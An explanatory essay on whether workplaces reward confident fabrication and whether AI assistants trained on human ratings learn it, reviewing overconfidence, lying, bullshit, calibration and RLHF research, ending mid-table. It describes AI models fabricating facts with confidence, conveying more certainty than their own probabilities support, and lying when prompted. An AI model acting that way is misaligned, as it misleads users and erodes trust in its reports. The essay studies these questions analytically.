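# Do Organizations Reward Confident Fabrication, and Will AI Trained on Their Feedback Learn It?

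## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Confident fabrication means presenting a definite claim as known without an adequate basis for it. People do it at work, and so do AI assistants that run on large language models, which are programs that generate text by predicting it piece by piece. Psychologists and economists have long studied it in people, mostly as overconfidence, while machine-learning researchers study it in AI, mostly as "hallucination". If organizations reward people for sounding sure, and those same people's judgments help train AI, will the AI learn the same habit?

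Suppose a manager asks an analyst in a meeting how large the Polish market for refrigerated warehousing is, and she has never looked into it. She can say "€2.4 billion", "probably between one and four billion, but I'd have to check", or "I don't know". The manager doesn't know either, has no quick way to tell whether she took the €2.4 billion from a trade report or made it up, and may well think better of her for the number than for the range. An employee who types the same question into an AI assistant can get any of the same three answers, and may then rate the answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

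A model can abstain, which means declining to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal workings of the company's model, Claude, and found that it declined to speculate by default. It answered only when something inhibited that default.

Still, it is only a hypothesis that findings about analysts carry over to assistants, or the reverse. That hypothesis needs its own evidence before we can use a study of job interviews to predict what a model will do, or an experiment on a model to infer how managers treat their staff.

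### Three forms of overconfidence

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy reviewed the research and found that psychologists had been using the word "overconfidence" for three different things.

Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did. For example, a student believes she got five out of ten quiz questions right when she got three. Overplacement is thinking you rank higher than you do, as when she believes her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. If 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and 20 of them scored above five, their judgments are overprecise. About 64% of the empirical studies measured overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement.

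The distinction matters because the three don't go together. Moore and Healy gave 82 participants 18 ten-question trivia quizzes and paid them in a way that rewarded honest probabilities. After each quiz, before seeing the answers, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the hard quizzes, where the average score was 0.71, people overestimated their own scores by 0.79 points but placed themselves 1.36 points too low relative to the other person. On the easy quizzes, both errors reversed, and people underestimated their own scores by 0.22 points but placed themselves 0.48 points too high.

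Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less. After a surprisingly hard quiz, they guess a score for themselves that is too close to what they expected beforehand, and their guess for the other person is even closer to what they expected.

Overprecision, by contrast, appeared at every level of difficulty, and the theory does little to explain why. For each estimate, Moore and Healy took the range of scores in which the participant's total confidence was closest to 90%. That confidence averaged 90.5%, but the true score fell within the range only 73.1% of the time.

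These were trivia quizzes in a university laboratory, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to an office. The distinction between forms of overconfidence matters more, because a finding that managers rank themselves too highly is not direct evidence of whether their forecasts are too narrow. Overprecision is the most relevant form for the analyst's market figure and for anything an assistant states as fact.

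### Bluffs, lies, bullshit and fabrication

Overconfidence is sincere: the person really is that sure. But the manager hears only "€2.4 billion", and several different things could lie behind it.

| Name | What is going on when the analyst says "€2.4 billion" |
| --- | --- |
| Sincere overconfidence | She believes the figure and is surer of it than her evidence allows |
| Bluff | She half-remembers the figure and puts on a certainty she doesn't feel |
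| Lie | She believes the figure is wrong and wants the manager to accept it |
| Bullshit | She doesn't care whether it is right, because she only wants to look prepared |
| Confident fabrication | She has no adequate basis for the figure and presents it as known, whatever she believes or intends |

The rows overlap. Confident fabrication in particular overlaps with the others, because it is defined by the basis for the claim, whatever the speaker's state of mind.

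Lying has the strictest definition. The traditional one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is untrue, but the comrade turns out to be there. Under the traditional definition, the prisoner still lied.

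An invented market figure fits this definition badly, since the analyst may have no view on whether €2.4 billion is wrong. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* by Carson gives a broader condition, under which a lie requires that the speaker either believes the statement is false or doesn't believe it is true. The analyst's number could still be a lie under that condition.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* describes her better. A liar has to think he knows the truth, because he deliberately says something else. A bullshitter hides that he doesn't care whether what he says is true, though it may be. Frankfurt places bluffing closer to bullshit than to lying, because a bluff is more a matter of fakery than of falsity. He calls bullshit "unavoidable whenever circumstances require someone to talk without knowing what he is talking about", as many meetings do.

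A model can commit confident fabrication even if we don't assume that it has intentions. The commentary *New sources of inaccuracy?* describes how, in February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. Google did not intend to mislead anyone, and we can see that the claim had no adequate basis without a theory of machine minds. A model can also show overprecision without having intentions, because measuring it takes only stated probabilities and a record of what was true.

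The remaining terms refer to beliefs and aims, so researchers have looked for observable substitutes. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that it makes little sense to ascribe literal beliefs to a model, but that its behavior can still distinguish fabrication, good-faith error and deception. If a model is asked for the market figure twenty times and the answers scatter (€0.9 billion, €7 billion, €2.4 billion), it is making them up. If it gives €2.4 billion every time and is wrong, the error probably comes from what it absorbed in training, much like a person's good-faith mistake. An answer that changes with what the listener already knows is a sign of something like deception. Shanahan and colleagues were describing models before any training on human feedback, and they leave open how well their account fits models after it.

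*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) counts a wrong answer to a plain factual question as a hallucination, and counts it as a lie when the model has the right answer available and the prompt gives it a reason to produce something else. "Intent" is then a feature of the prompt, which the experimenter controls.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) define an index of bullshit in *Machine Bullshit*. They ask a model a multiple-choice question about whether a statement is true and record the probability *p* that it assigns to "true". Then they record what the model claims in conversation as *y*, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. The index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*. If a shopping assistant claims that a phone supports 5G just as often when *p* is 0.1 as when it is 0.9, the correlation is zero and the index is 1, which means complete indifference. A model that is honestly mistaken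 scores low because its claims still follow its own probabilities, and a consistent liar also scores low because its claims follow them in reverse.

Liang and colleagues go further and treat models as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense, a view Shanahan and colleagues would reject. The index can be computed whichever side is right. The same comparison gives a workable definition of a model's "bluff" as wording that conveys more certainty than the model's own probability supports.

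*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that assistants trained on human approval meet Frankfurt's definition by design, because approval carries no information about truth. This seems too strong, because approval does carry some information about truth when a rater looks up the market figure and marks down the wrong one. The amount depends on the verification rate, the share of answers that raters check before judging them.

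### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Of the claims that a well-calibrated speaker makes at 80% confidence, 80% are true. Checking this takes a batch of claims, since a single one is just right or wrong. Here are twenty invented ones, from an analyst or an assistant:

| Stated confidence | Claims | True | Share true | Confidence minus accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
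| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | +20 points |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | +20 points |
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 80% | −20 points |
| All (average 80%) | 20 | 14 | 70% | +10 points |

The bottom row gives the overall gap. Average confidence is 80% and accuracy is 70%, so the speaker is overconfident by 10 points. That figure understates how far confidence is from accuracy in each row, because the underconfident claims at 60% cancel some of the overconfident ones. Ignoring the signs and weighting each row by its number of claims gives (10 × 20 + 5 × 20 + 5 × 20) / 20, or 20 points. The first measure is still useful for showing whether a speaker is overconfident on balance. By that measure, the ranges in Moore and Healy's experiment show a gap of 17.4 points.

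Twenty claims are far too few to judge anyone's calibration. A perfectly calibrated speaker who makes five claims at 80% confidence will get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time by chance.

A person can be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who attached 70% to every claim in the table would have a gap of zero but wouldn't help the listener tell true claims from false ones. Abstentions, such as "I don't know", never enter the table, so an assistant could look well calibrated by answering almost nothing. A fair test therefore also reports how often the assistant answered.

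Most workplace claims come without a stated probability. Readers take a flat "€2.4 billion" as nearly certain and a hedge such as "probably" as less certain, but how much less is unclear. Anyone who measures calibration in ordinary prose has to decide what probability each wording expresses.

### How ratings shape an assistant

Training begins with pretraining. The developer runs a vast body of text through a neural network and adjusts the network until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Shanahan and colleagues note that such a model, left as it is, naturally makes things up.

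Next, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the one they think is better. The records of these choices are the preference data. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer need not be correct, since both answers can be wrong.

People can't judge every answer a model might give, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, on the comparisons to predict how highly raters would score a new answer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

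If raters tend to prefer "€2.4 billion" to "between one and four billion", the reward model will learn to predict that preference, and the assistant will increasingly give single figures, whether or not they are right. But developers also use ratings by other AI models and, in fields like mathematics, automatic checks of the answer. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI ratings used to train the latest models is unknown.

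### Four conditions

For organizations' taste for confidence to end up in AI, four things have to be true:

1. Workplaces reward unfounded confidence.
2. The people who work in them show the same tendency when they rate AI answers.
3. Their ratings reach training.
4. Training turns those ratings into behavior.

Each can be false while the others are true. A company might promote people who sound sure because it mistakes their confidence for commitment or leadership, qualities nobody looks for in software. Someone rating answers alone, with a search engine open, may also be much harder to impress than a manager listening to a presentation.

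The ratings may never reach training. Lambert observes that some applications use them only to evaluate models, and that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. Those raters also have workplace incentives, but different ones from the analyst's. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists whether labels from a workplace transfer to end users as an open question. He also describes the link from data to behavior as largely unaudited, because companies keep their training closed.

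Requiring all four is demanding. If each had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the rest, the chance of all four would be 24%. (The 70% is only for illustration.)

A model that fabricates confidently is also weak evidence that the chain holds. Pretraining can produce the behavior without any ratings, and raters who can't check an answer might favor the confident one even if all their employers had punished bluffing. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train copies of one model on ratings from organizations that treat unfounded claims differently, then compare how often the copies fabricate confidently.

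## Why listeners take confidence for competence, and when they stop

The manager who hears "€2.4 billion" can't check the figure during the meeting, but can notice whether the analyst hesitates. Psychologists have run experiments on what listeners conclude from such cues, and on what they do when they learn that the speaker was wrong. Most of the experiments took place in laboratories or online, so they are only indirect evidence about the first of the four conditions, that workplaces reward unfounded confidence. But they suggest how workplaces could come to reward it even if everyone there would prefer accurate advice.

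### Overconfidence and status

Psychologists have mostly attributed overplacement, the belief that one ranks higher than one does, to people's wish to think well of themselves. In *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (2012), Anderson, Brion and colleagues ran six studies to test another possibility, that overplacement raises a person's standing with others.

In one study, 38 pairs of people did a geography task, and partners rated each other's competence and status (the respect and influence a person has in a group). People who were overconfident about their own ability got higher ratings on both.

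The simplest way to measure overconfidence would be to subtract a person's true rank from the rank they claim. But then low scorers tend to look overconfident and high scorers modest, because the score is part of the measure. Anderson and colleagues used a residual instead, which is what remains of a person's self-rating after allowing for how well they did:

overconfidence = self-rating − (*a* + *b* × score)

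Here *a* and *b* describe the straight line that best predicts self-ratings from scores across all participants. If people who score 7 typically place themselves at the 60th percentile, a woman who scores 7 and places herself at the 80th has a residual of +20, and a man with the same score who places himself at the 45th has a residual of −15. Comparing them shows the effect of extra confidence when skill is equal.

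But residuals always average zero, so even in a group where everyone was too modest, the least modest person would be labeled "overconfident". Strictly, the finding is that among equally able people, those with a higher opinion of themselves got more respect.

Anderson and colleagues found that overconfidence raised people's status both in pairs who worked together for an hour and in longer-lasting groups, where members had more time to judge each other's ability. Because respect might make people confident, rather than the other way round, they used experiments as well as observation, and found the effect in both.

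In the fourth study, Anderson and colleagues examined how overconfidence makes people seem competent. They used a lens analysis, a method that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. A partner can see how someone behaves but not what they believe about their own ability. The researcher therefore measures which behaviors go with overconfidence, and separately which behaviors make observers think a person is competent. Only behaviors that do both can contribute to the effect. Suppose overconfident people talk more and fidget less. If observers treat talking as a sign of competence but ignore fidgeting, only the talking makes overconfident people seem more competent.

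Anderson and colleagues found that overconfident people behave in ways that make them look competent. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) summarize the pattern: overconfident people speak first, dominate the conversation, sound authoritative and defer little to others. They rarely say how sure they are, which matters a great deal when listeners learn the truth.

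In the last two studies, Anderson and colleagues measured people's desire for status in one and manipulated it in the other, and found that wanting status makes people more overconfident. If that holds at work, a company where everyone is competing for status will get more overconfidence than one where they aren't, even if both hire the same people.

Markets for advice work similarly. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), Radzevick and Moore ran three experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. In one, the advisers competed with other sellers, and in another, each was paired with a customer. The advisers were overconfident in both, which helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they had competitors.

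A plausible reason is that an adviser whose customer has no alternative only has to sound worth listening to, while one with rivals has to sound better than they do. If a rival claims to be 80% sure, an adviser can get ahead by claiming to be 85% sure, whatever either of them knows. Competition drove up overconfidence in Radzevick and Moore's third experiment even though the advisers varied in quality, which might have let good ones win customers through skill.

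Such contests are common in offices, for instance when three team leads pitch for one budget. It is unclear whether the same escalation happens there, because colleagues know more about each other than buyers and sellers in an experiment do.

### Why it can be reasonable to trust a sure voice

The listeners may have been reasonable to treat confidence as a sign of competence, since it is one whenever competent advisers sound sure more often than weak ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all advisers are competent, and that competent advisers sound sure 80% of the time and weak ones 40%. Out of 100 advisers, 40 competent and 20 weak ones will sound sure. A listener who knows only that an adviser sounds sure should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the adviser is competent from 1/2 to 2/3. Of the 40 advisers who sound unsure, only 10 are competent, so for them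 the estimate should fall to 1/4.

This only works while weak advisers sound sure less often than competent ones:

| How often weak advisers sound sure | Chance that a sure-sounding adviser is competent | Chance that an unsure-sounding adviser is competent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 67% | 25% |
| 60% | 57% | 33% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |

In the bottom row, less competent people sound sure exactly as often as competent people, so sounding sure is no evidence of competence and a sensible listener would ignore it.

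In the top row, sounding sure raises the listener's estimate that an adviser is competent from 25% to 67%, so weak advisers are tempted to fake confidence. Each one who does so makes confidence a slightly less reliable signal for everybody, but suffers almost none of the harm. Competent advisers face similar pressure, because one who honestly sounds unsure is also rated at 25%. Listeners may go on trusting confidence long after it has stopped indicating competence, especially if they seldom learn how the advice turned out.

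A confident tone is also weaker evidence about the claim than about the speaker. Suppose half of advisers are competent, and that competent advisers are right 90% of the time and weak ones 50%, however sure they sound. Before hearing anyone speak, a listener should expect advice to be right 70% of the time. If a sure voice raises the chance that the adviser is competent from 1/2 to 2/3, the chance that the advice is right rises to 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 50%, or about 77%. That is a gain of only 7 points, compared with 17 for the adviser's competence. Even when confidence does indicate competence, a manager who treats "she clearly knows her stuff" as nearly the same thing as "the market is worth €2.4 billion" is overreacting.

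The geography experiment doesn't by itself show that people judge badly, because partners who couldn't see each other's true scores may have made a fair inference from what they could see. Overconfident people still benefited, since they behaved like people who knew more.

### Doubt about the advice and doubt about the adviser

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Gaertig and Simmons tested whether listeners dislike uncertainty, as the rewards for sounding sure might suggest. If they do, the analyst's range would lose to her single figure. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice, forecast uncertain events such as the results of sports matches, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

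Participants rated advisers who opened with "I am not sure" worse than those who spoke confidently, as in earlier research. But they didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for calling one outcome "more likely" than another. Gaertig's dissertation, *(when) Do Consumers Prefer Uncertainty?*, reports that when people had to choose between a certain and an uncertain adviser, they tended to prefer the uncertain one.

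Listeners seem to mind more when advisers doubt their own knowledge than when they say the outcome is uncertain. An adviser who says "There's a 70% chance that the home side wins" admits that the match could go either way but still sounds in command of the subject. Saying "I'm not sure, but I think the home side will win" suggests that someone else might know better. This fits the arithmetic above, because weak advisers probably say "I'm not sure" more often than competent ones, so it counts against the speaker, while giving a sensible probability takes some knowledge.

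The analyst has more options, then, than a bluff and a confession:

| | She sounds sure of herself | She sounds unsure of herself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single figure | "It's €2.4 billion." | "I'm not sure, but maybe €2.4 billion." |
| Range | "Between one and four billion, because the estimates differ on what counts as refrigerated." | "Probably between one and four billion, but I'd have to check." |

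Gaertig and Simmons's results predict that the manager will rate the answers in the right column lower and the two on the left about equally. The honest answer from the earlier example is at the bottom right, so it may lose to "€2.4 billion" because it includes "I'd have to check", not because it gives a range.

She can't simply move to the bottom left. If she has never looked into the market, she doesn't know whether the estimates differ or why, and inventing a reason for a range is also confident fabrication. The finding helps people who know how uncertain something is more than it helps someone who has no idea and can only honestly say "I don't know".

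A follow-up by Gaertig and Simmons (2023) examined whether adding a range to a best guess makes people more or less likely to take an adviser's forecast over their own. For example, an adviser who says that a stock will probably rise by 5% can add that they are 95% sure the rise will be between 1% and 9%. In a conference talk, Rude (2023) listed this among several studies in which experts who gave ranges seemed no less credible than others, and sometimes more. Rude contrasted these studies with the work of Anderson, Radzevick and their colleagues, where overly precise predictions appeared to help.

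Rude suggested that the two sets of findings might differ because of the kind of uncertainty listeners think they face. People distinguish between matters of chance and things that somebody could know. No one knows who will win next Saturday's match, so a probability is the best that any adviser can offer. But the size of the Polish market for refrigerated warehousing is a fact about the present, and someone has probably estimated it. If an analyst answers that kind of question with a wide range, her manager may mainly conclude that she hasn't done the research.

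If Rude is right, Gaertig and Simmons's reassuring result is least reliable where confident fabrication is easiest. Many questions people ask each other at work have answers that somebody could look up, such as what a contract says, how many customers left last quarter, or whether a supplier has the right certificate. A study that kept the adviser's wording constant and varied only whether the answer was already knowable would help to settle this.

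### What happens when the truth comes out

Two groups of researchers looked at what listeners do when they learn that a confident person was wrong, and got opposite results.

*When Overconfidence Is Revealed to Others* (Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, 2013) reports three studies that either measured people's overconfidence in groups or had someone act it out through tone of voice and posture. Confident people again got more status at first. Participants then received clear, objective information about how well each person had done. According to Tenney and colleagues, they still didn't give overconfident people lower status than people who had seen themselves accurately. These results suggest that overconfidence brings a gain in status until the truth comes out and no net loss afterwards.

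Tenney's earlier work, however, found that witnesses who were confident but wrong about one memory became less believable when they were confident about other memories. In *Complex Social Consequences of Self-Knowledge* (2011), Tenney and Spellman found that people first preferred overconfident job applicants to more modest ones. But once people knew that an applicant had exaggerated a crucial job skill, they passed that applicant over, even though the others were no more skilled.

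Tenney and colleagues noticed that the witnesses and applicants had put their confidence into words, while Kennedy and colleagues had mostly looked at confidence in voice, posture and behavior. So Tenney's team ran a series of experiments comparing the two.

In the first, 444 people recruited online took a short test in which they guessed emotions from photographs of faces. They then chose one of two men, one confident and one cautious, as a partner for a second round, in which the pair's average score determined their chance of winning $50. Some participants read what each man had said about his practice test. The confident man claimed to have done better than "the vast majority", and the cautious man thought he was probably below average. The other participants watched videos of about 30 seconds in which the men talked about things like where they were from and never mentioned the test.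 The confident man spread his arms over the chairs beside him, while the cautious man hunched and spoke softly.

Participants chose a candidate, learned that both candidates had scored below average, and chose again. Tenney and colleagues repeated this with a different task, with women as the candidates, and in a laboratory where students met the male candidates face to face. The table shows the share who chose the confident candidate before and after seeing the scores.

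| Experiment | Confidence in words | Confidence in manner only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Male candidates, 444 people online | 68% → 40% | 69% → 67% |
| Male candidates, guessing ages, 201 people online | 59% → 36% | 69% → 66% |
| Female candidates, 311 people online | 69% → 38% | 71% → 66% |
| Male candidates, 256 students in a laboratory | 60% → 37% | 66% → 65% |

Before people saw the candidates' scores, it hardly mattered how a candidate had shown confidence. Afterwards, most people rejected the candidate who had boasted and kept the one who had only looked confident, even though both had scored equally badly.

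The participants' ratings of the candidates complicate this a little. In the first experiment, on a scale from 1 to 6, ratings of the man who had boasted in words fell from 4.39 to 2.80, and ratings of the man who had only looked confident fell from 4.12 to 2.82. The difference between the two falls was borderline significant for male candidates and not significant for female candidates.

A good part of the reversal came from the cautious candidates. Stating his doubt protected one candidate's rating: the man who said he was probably below average stayed at 3.19, while the one who had only looked timid dropped from 3.07 to 2.45. The first man had also been right about himself, so participants may have been rewarding accuracy more than caution. But in the laboratory experiment both candidates turned out to be average, so the cautious one had underrated himself, and his rating still rose from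 3.81 to 4.13. In that experiment, the boaster's rating clearly fell further than that of the man who had only looked confident.

### Plausible deniability

Tenney and colleagues explain the difference by plausible deniability, meaning that a person can credibly deny having conveyed something. When someone claims to have beaten most people on a test, the score can prove them wrong. A loud voice and a relaxed posture don't correspond to any particular claim, so listeners can't tell whether the speaker is 60% or 95% sure, or of what. Manner is also hard to report. A colleague can repeat a sentence word for word to someone who wasn't in the room, but can hardly reproduce how the speaker sat.

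In one experiment with 462 people, two candidates responded to their poor scores by saying that they had expected them and had never been confident. Participants found this much more believable from the candidate who had only looked confident (3.63 out of 6) than from the one who had boasted in words (2.33).

Another possible explanation was that people might like a confident manner so much that they forgive it even when it turns out to be empty. To test which explanation was right, Tenney and colleagues showed 536 participants a man silently tapping answers into a tablet for 20 seconds, either briskly and nodding or slowly and hesitating. They told some participants that he was taking the emotion test, and told others, who saw the same behavior, that he was rating products. Both groups then learned that he had done badly on the emotion test.

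The story about the tablet affected how much support the confident candidate lost. Among those who thought they had watched him take the test, the share choosing him dropped from 83% to 47%. Among those who thought he was rating products, it dropped from 77% to 63%. People can therefore hold body language against someone if it is clearly about the thing he got wrong. But the 47% isn't statistically distinguishable from an even split, so in that condition the confident candidate lost his advantage without clearly falling behind.

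The last experiment is closest to the analyst and her manager. In it, 302 students played managers judging two advisers, who each recommended two courses of action. One adviser was confident about both recommendations, and the other was hesitant about one of his. Some students watched videos of the advisers with sound and also read how confident each adviser said he was. Some had sound but no written statement, and some watched without sound, so they couldn't tell what an adviser was confident about. In each group, between 71% and 83% thought the more confident adviser was better at the job.

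The students then learned that each adviser had been right once and wrong once, and were asked whom they would believe about another decision. Of those who had read the statements, 68% picked the cautious adviser, as did 62% of those who had only heard them. Those who had watched silent videos leaned toward the confident adviser, but not significantly.

None of the three groups significantly favored either adviser when asked who was better at the job overall. In the silent condition, the confident adviser also lost his lead in the ratings, which went from 4.44 against 3.67 to 3.50 against 3.53. A vague manner had preserved the advantage of the candidates in the table, but it only kept him from falling behind. The most robust loss was in how much people would trust the adviser's next claim.

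Together, the experiments explain the disagreement fairly well. Kennedy and colleagues found no net penalty because they looked at confidence that people could disown, whereas Tenney and Spellman's applicants had claimed a specific skill and were penalized when the claim proved false. The type of overconfidence doesn't seem to matter much. Most of the candidates had ranked themselves too highly, while the confident adviser in the last experiment was too sure that his decisions were right. Listeners reacted similarly to both.

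The analyst's answer falls somewhere in between. She stated "€2.4 billion" in words, and someone could show that it is wrong. But she never said how sure she was, so she can still call it a ballpark figure later. If she had written "I'm certain it's €2.4 billion" in an email, she would have much less room to do that. Tenney and colleagues point out that people can also escape by discrediting whoever reports the error. She could say that the trade report defines the market wrongly.

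The participants were online workers and students judging strangers, and the researchers expect the results to vary with culture and familiarity. People who have worked together for years may learn that a colleague sounds equally confident whether or not he knows the answer. Strangers, such as consultants and job applicants, have more to gain from sounding confident. Ronay and colleagues (2019) studied how overconfidence affects the selection of leaders.

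The experiments also made overconfidence easy to expose. In those comparing words with manner, participants learned the candidates' scores within minutes, and those in the verbal condition saw the boast reprinted alongside them. In an office, months may pass before anyone finds out what the market was worth, and by then the figure may have been copied through several slide decks.

### What a bluff pays

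Three things have to happen before a bluff costs the speaker anything. The claim has to be wrong, somebody has to find out, and somebody has to remember who made it. The probability of exposure, *e*, is therefore a product:

*e* = chance that the claim is wrong × chance that the outcome is revealed × chance that someone traces the claim to the speaker

Each chance assumes that the step before it has happened. Suppose a successful bluff gains the speaker 3 units of reputation and an exposed one costs 5, compared with an honest hedge, which we can set at zero. The expected payoff is then

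3 × (1 − *e*) − 5 × *e* = 3 − 8*e*

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in an office. With them, bluffing gains 2.2 at *e* = 0.1, breaks even at *e* = 0.375, and loses 1 at *e* = 0.5.

| Illustrative case | Wrong | Revealed | Traced | *e* | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A guess, spoken in a meeting | 2/3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | +2.2 |
| The same guess in a signed forecast that someone usually checks | 2/3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
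| A decent hunch stated as fact, always checked and traced | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | +0.6 |

The analyst is equally ignorant in the first two rows. Only what happens to her claim afterwards differs, and this is enough to turn a bluff that benefits her into one that harms her. Showing confidence only through manner makes tracing less likely. If Kennedy and colleagues' result held exactly, the loss would be zero, and a bluff would benefit her at any *e* below 1. The psychologist John Petrocelli has directly tested whether accountability makes people less willing to talk about things they know nothing about.

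If the manager gives some credit for a well-argued range, as Gaertig and Simmons's participants might, the honest answer could be worth 1 instead of zero. The bluff is then worth more than the honest answer only while *e* is below 0.25.

In the last row of the table, the analyst is 70% sure but speaks as though she were certain. Even though everyone checks and remembers what she said, she still gains on average by bluffing, because *e* can never be higher than the chance that she is wrong. Catching errors therefore deters wild guesses more easily than this kind of overstatement. To deter her even with perfect checking, the loss would have to be more than 7 instead of 5. With the chances of revelation and tracing from the meeting in the first row, *e* would be only 0.045, and the loss would have to be about 64.

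## Whether hiring and promotion favor the overconfident

An employer filling a management post usually knows more than the participants in those experiments did. It has a CV, references and test results, and has sometimes watched the person work for years. A bad choice is also expensive. So overconfidence may not help people get jobs, even if it wins them respect from strangers.

### Five studies of who looks like a leader

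Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues (2019) ran five studies on this in *Playing the trump card*. In the first three, they measured overconfidence with a 24-question general knowledge quiz. For each question, such as how many days a hen needs to incubate an egg, people picked one of three answers and stated how sure they were, from 33% (a pure guess) to 100%. As their measure of overconfidence, they used the residual of each person's average confidence, as Anderson and colleagues had done with self-ratings. This residual correlated at 0.97 with the simple gap between confidence and accuracy, so it is close to the overall calibration gap described earlier.

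In the table, *r* is a correlation and *d* is an effect measured in standard deviations. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Study | Who took part | What the judges did | Link with confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Field study | 76 applicants for a leadership post, 12 HR consultants | Scored applicants after a day of interviews and exercises | *r* = 0.35 or 0.27 with "leading and deciding"; 0.05 with the average score |
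| Job talks | 140 students, a panel of two | Rated a five-minute talk | *d* = 0.38 for non-verbal quality; 0.26 for the whole talk (not significant) |
| Silent clips with CVs | 120 of those students, 725 online raters | Rated suitability as a leader | *d* = 0.39 |
| 2016 US primaries | 254 people online | Said how likely they were to vote for each candidate | 0.16 standard deviations for each one of perceived confidence |
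| Simulation | No people | Simulated voters chose among simulated candidates | Confidence rose from election to election |

None of the five studies measured actual hiring, promotion or voting decisions. The field study came closest, because the applicants were seeking a real job and the consultants assessed applicants for a living. Ronay and colleagues describe its result as a link between overconfidence and hiring recommendations, but the outcome they analyzed was the consultants' competency ratings, and they don't report who got the job.

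The size of the link is also uncertain. The article reports a correlation of 0.35 between overconfidence and "leading and deciding" in its text, but 0.27 in its table, based on the 57 applicants who had a score for it. Overconfidence would explain about 12% of the variation in those scores at the higher figure and 7% at the lower one. The table also shows that overconfident applicants did better on "adapting and coping" and worse on "organizing and executing". On average they scored about the same as everyone else, so the consultants apparently saw them as better leaders but not as better candidates overall.

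The consultants were bad at spotting overconfidence. They identified 23 of the 58 applicants who were overconfident on the quiz, and thought 10 of the 18 underconfident applicants were overconfident. They gave lower average scores to applicants they considered overconfident (*r* = −0.28), so they did disapprove of overconfidence, but they often misjudged who was overconfident. This may partly be because they were judging whether applicants overrated their job performance, and someone can be too sure of their quiz answers but realistic about how well they do their job.

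The job talks suggest that the consultants could have been responding to how overconfident people presented themselves. Two trained research assistants, described in the abstract as an expert panel, saw differences in overconfident students' eye contact, gestures and use of space, but not in what they said (*d* = 0.07). Overconfident students also kept more of their good mood through a stressful talk. Ronay and colleagues think this is why these students came across better, though they warn that their data can't establish it.

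For the third study, Ronay and colleagues took the first 30 seconds of videos of the talks, removed the sound, and paired each clip with both a strong and a weak CV. They therefore varied competence experimentally, while the differences in confidence were the students' own. A strong CV raised ratings of leadership suitability from 3.58 to 4.92 on a six-point scale. One standard deviation of extra overconfidence raised them by 0.07 with a strong CV and by 0.11 with a weak one, so changing the CV had at least twelve times as large an effect. On this evidence, overconfidence would rarely lead an employer to choose a weak candidate over a strong one. It could still decide between two finalists with about equally good CVs, which is a common choice at the end of a hiring process.

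The primaries study is the weakest evidence of the four with human participants. Respondents rated how confident and how competent Ted Cruz, Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders or Donald Trump seemed, and how likely they were to vote for that candidate. Perceived competence mattered far more than perceived confidence (0.72 against 0.16). But nobody measured whether a candidate's confidence was excessive, and people who already like a candidate probably rate them highly on everything.

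The simulation used these voting results to explore what might happen over many elections. A candidate's appeal was roughly

*v* = 0.72*k* + 0.16*c* + 0.09*kc*

where *k* is competence and *c* is displayed confidence. In each election, four candidates from a pool of 100 competed for 1,000 voters, and the three losers then copied the winner's level of confidence, with random errors. Over 2,000 elections confidence kept rising, more people voted, and the most competent of the four won less and less often.

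The formula shows how much this result depends on confidence having no upper limit. A candidate of average competence (*k* = 0) needs *c* = 4.5 to be as attractive as a rival with average confidence and *k* = 1. Hardly anyone is 4.5 standard deviations more confident than average, but simulated candidates can reach that level by copying each other, and simulated voters never find it off-putting. Ronay and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction would weaken if voters changed their preferences after electing incompetent people.

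### How to promote overconfidence without admiring it

A company could also promote overconfident people without anyone finding them impressive. Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*, showed this with a mathematical model of managers competing to become chief executive. It works like this:

1. Each manager chooses projects using private information about how they will turn out.
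2. An overconfident manager thinks this information is more precise than it is, and so underestimates the risk of the projects.
3. Riskier projects produce more variable results, both good and bad.
4. The board promotes the manager with the best results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful manager's division makes a profit of either €9 million or €11 million, with equal probability, and a bold manager's makes either €4 million or €16 million. Both average €10 million. If they are the only two candidates, the bold manager wins whenever her projects succeed, which is half the time. Her larger spread gives her no advantage at all. But she gains one as soon as more careful managers join the contest:

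| Number of careful rivals | Bold manager's chance of promotion | Each careful manager's chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
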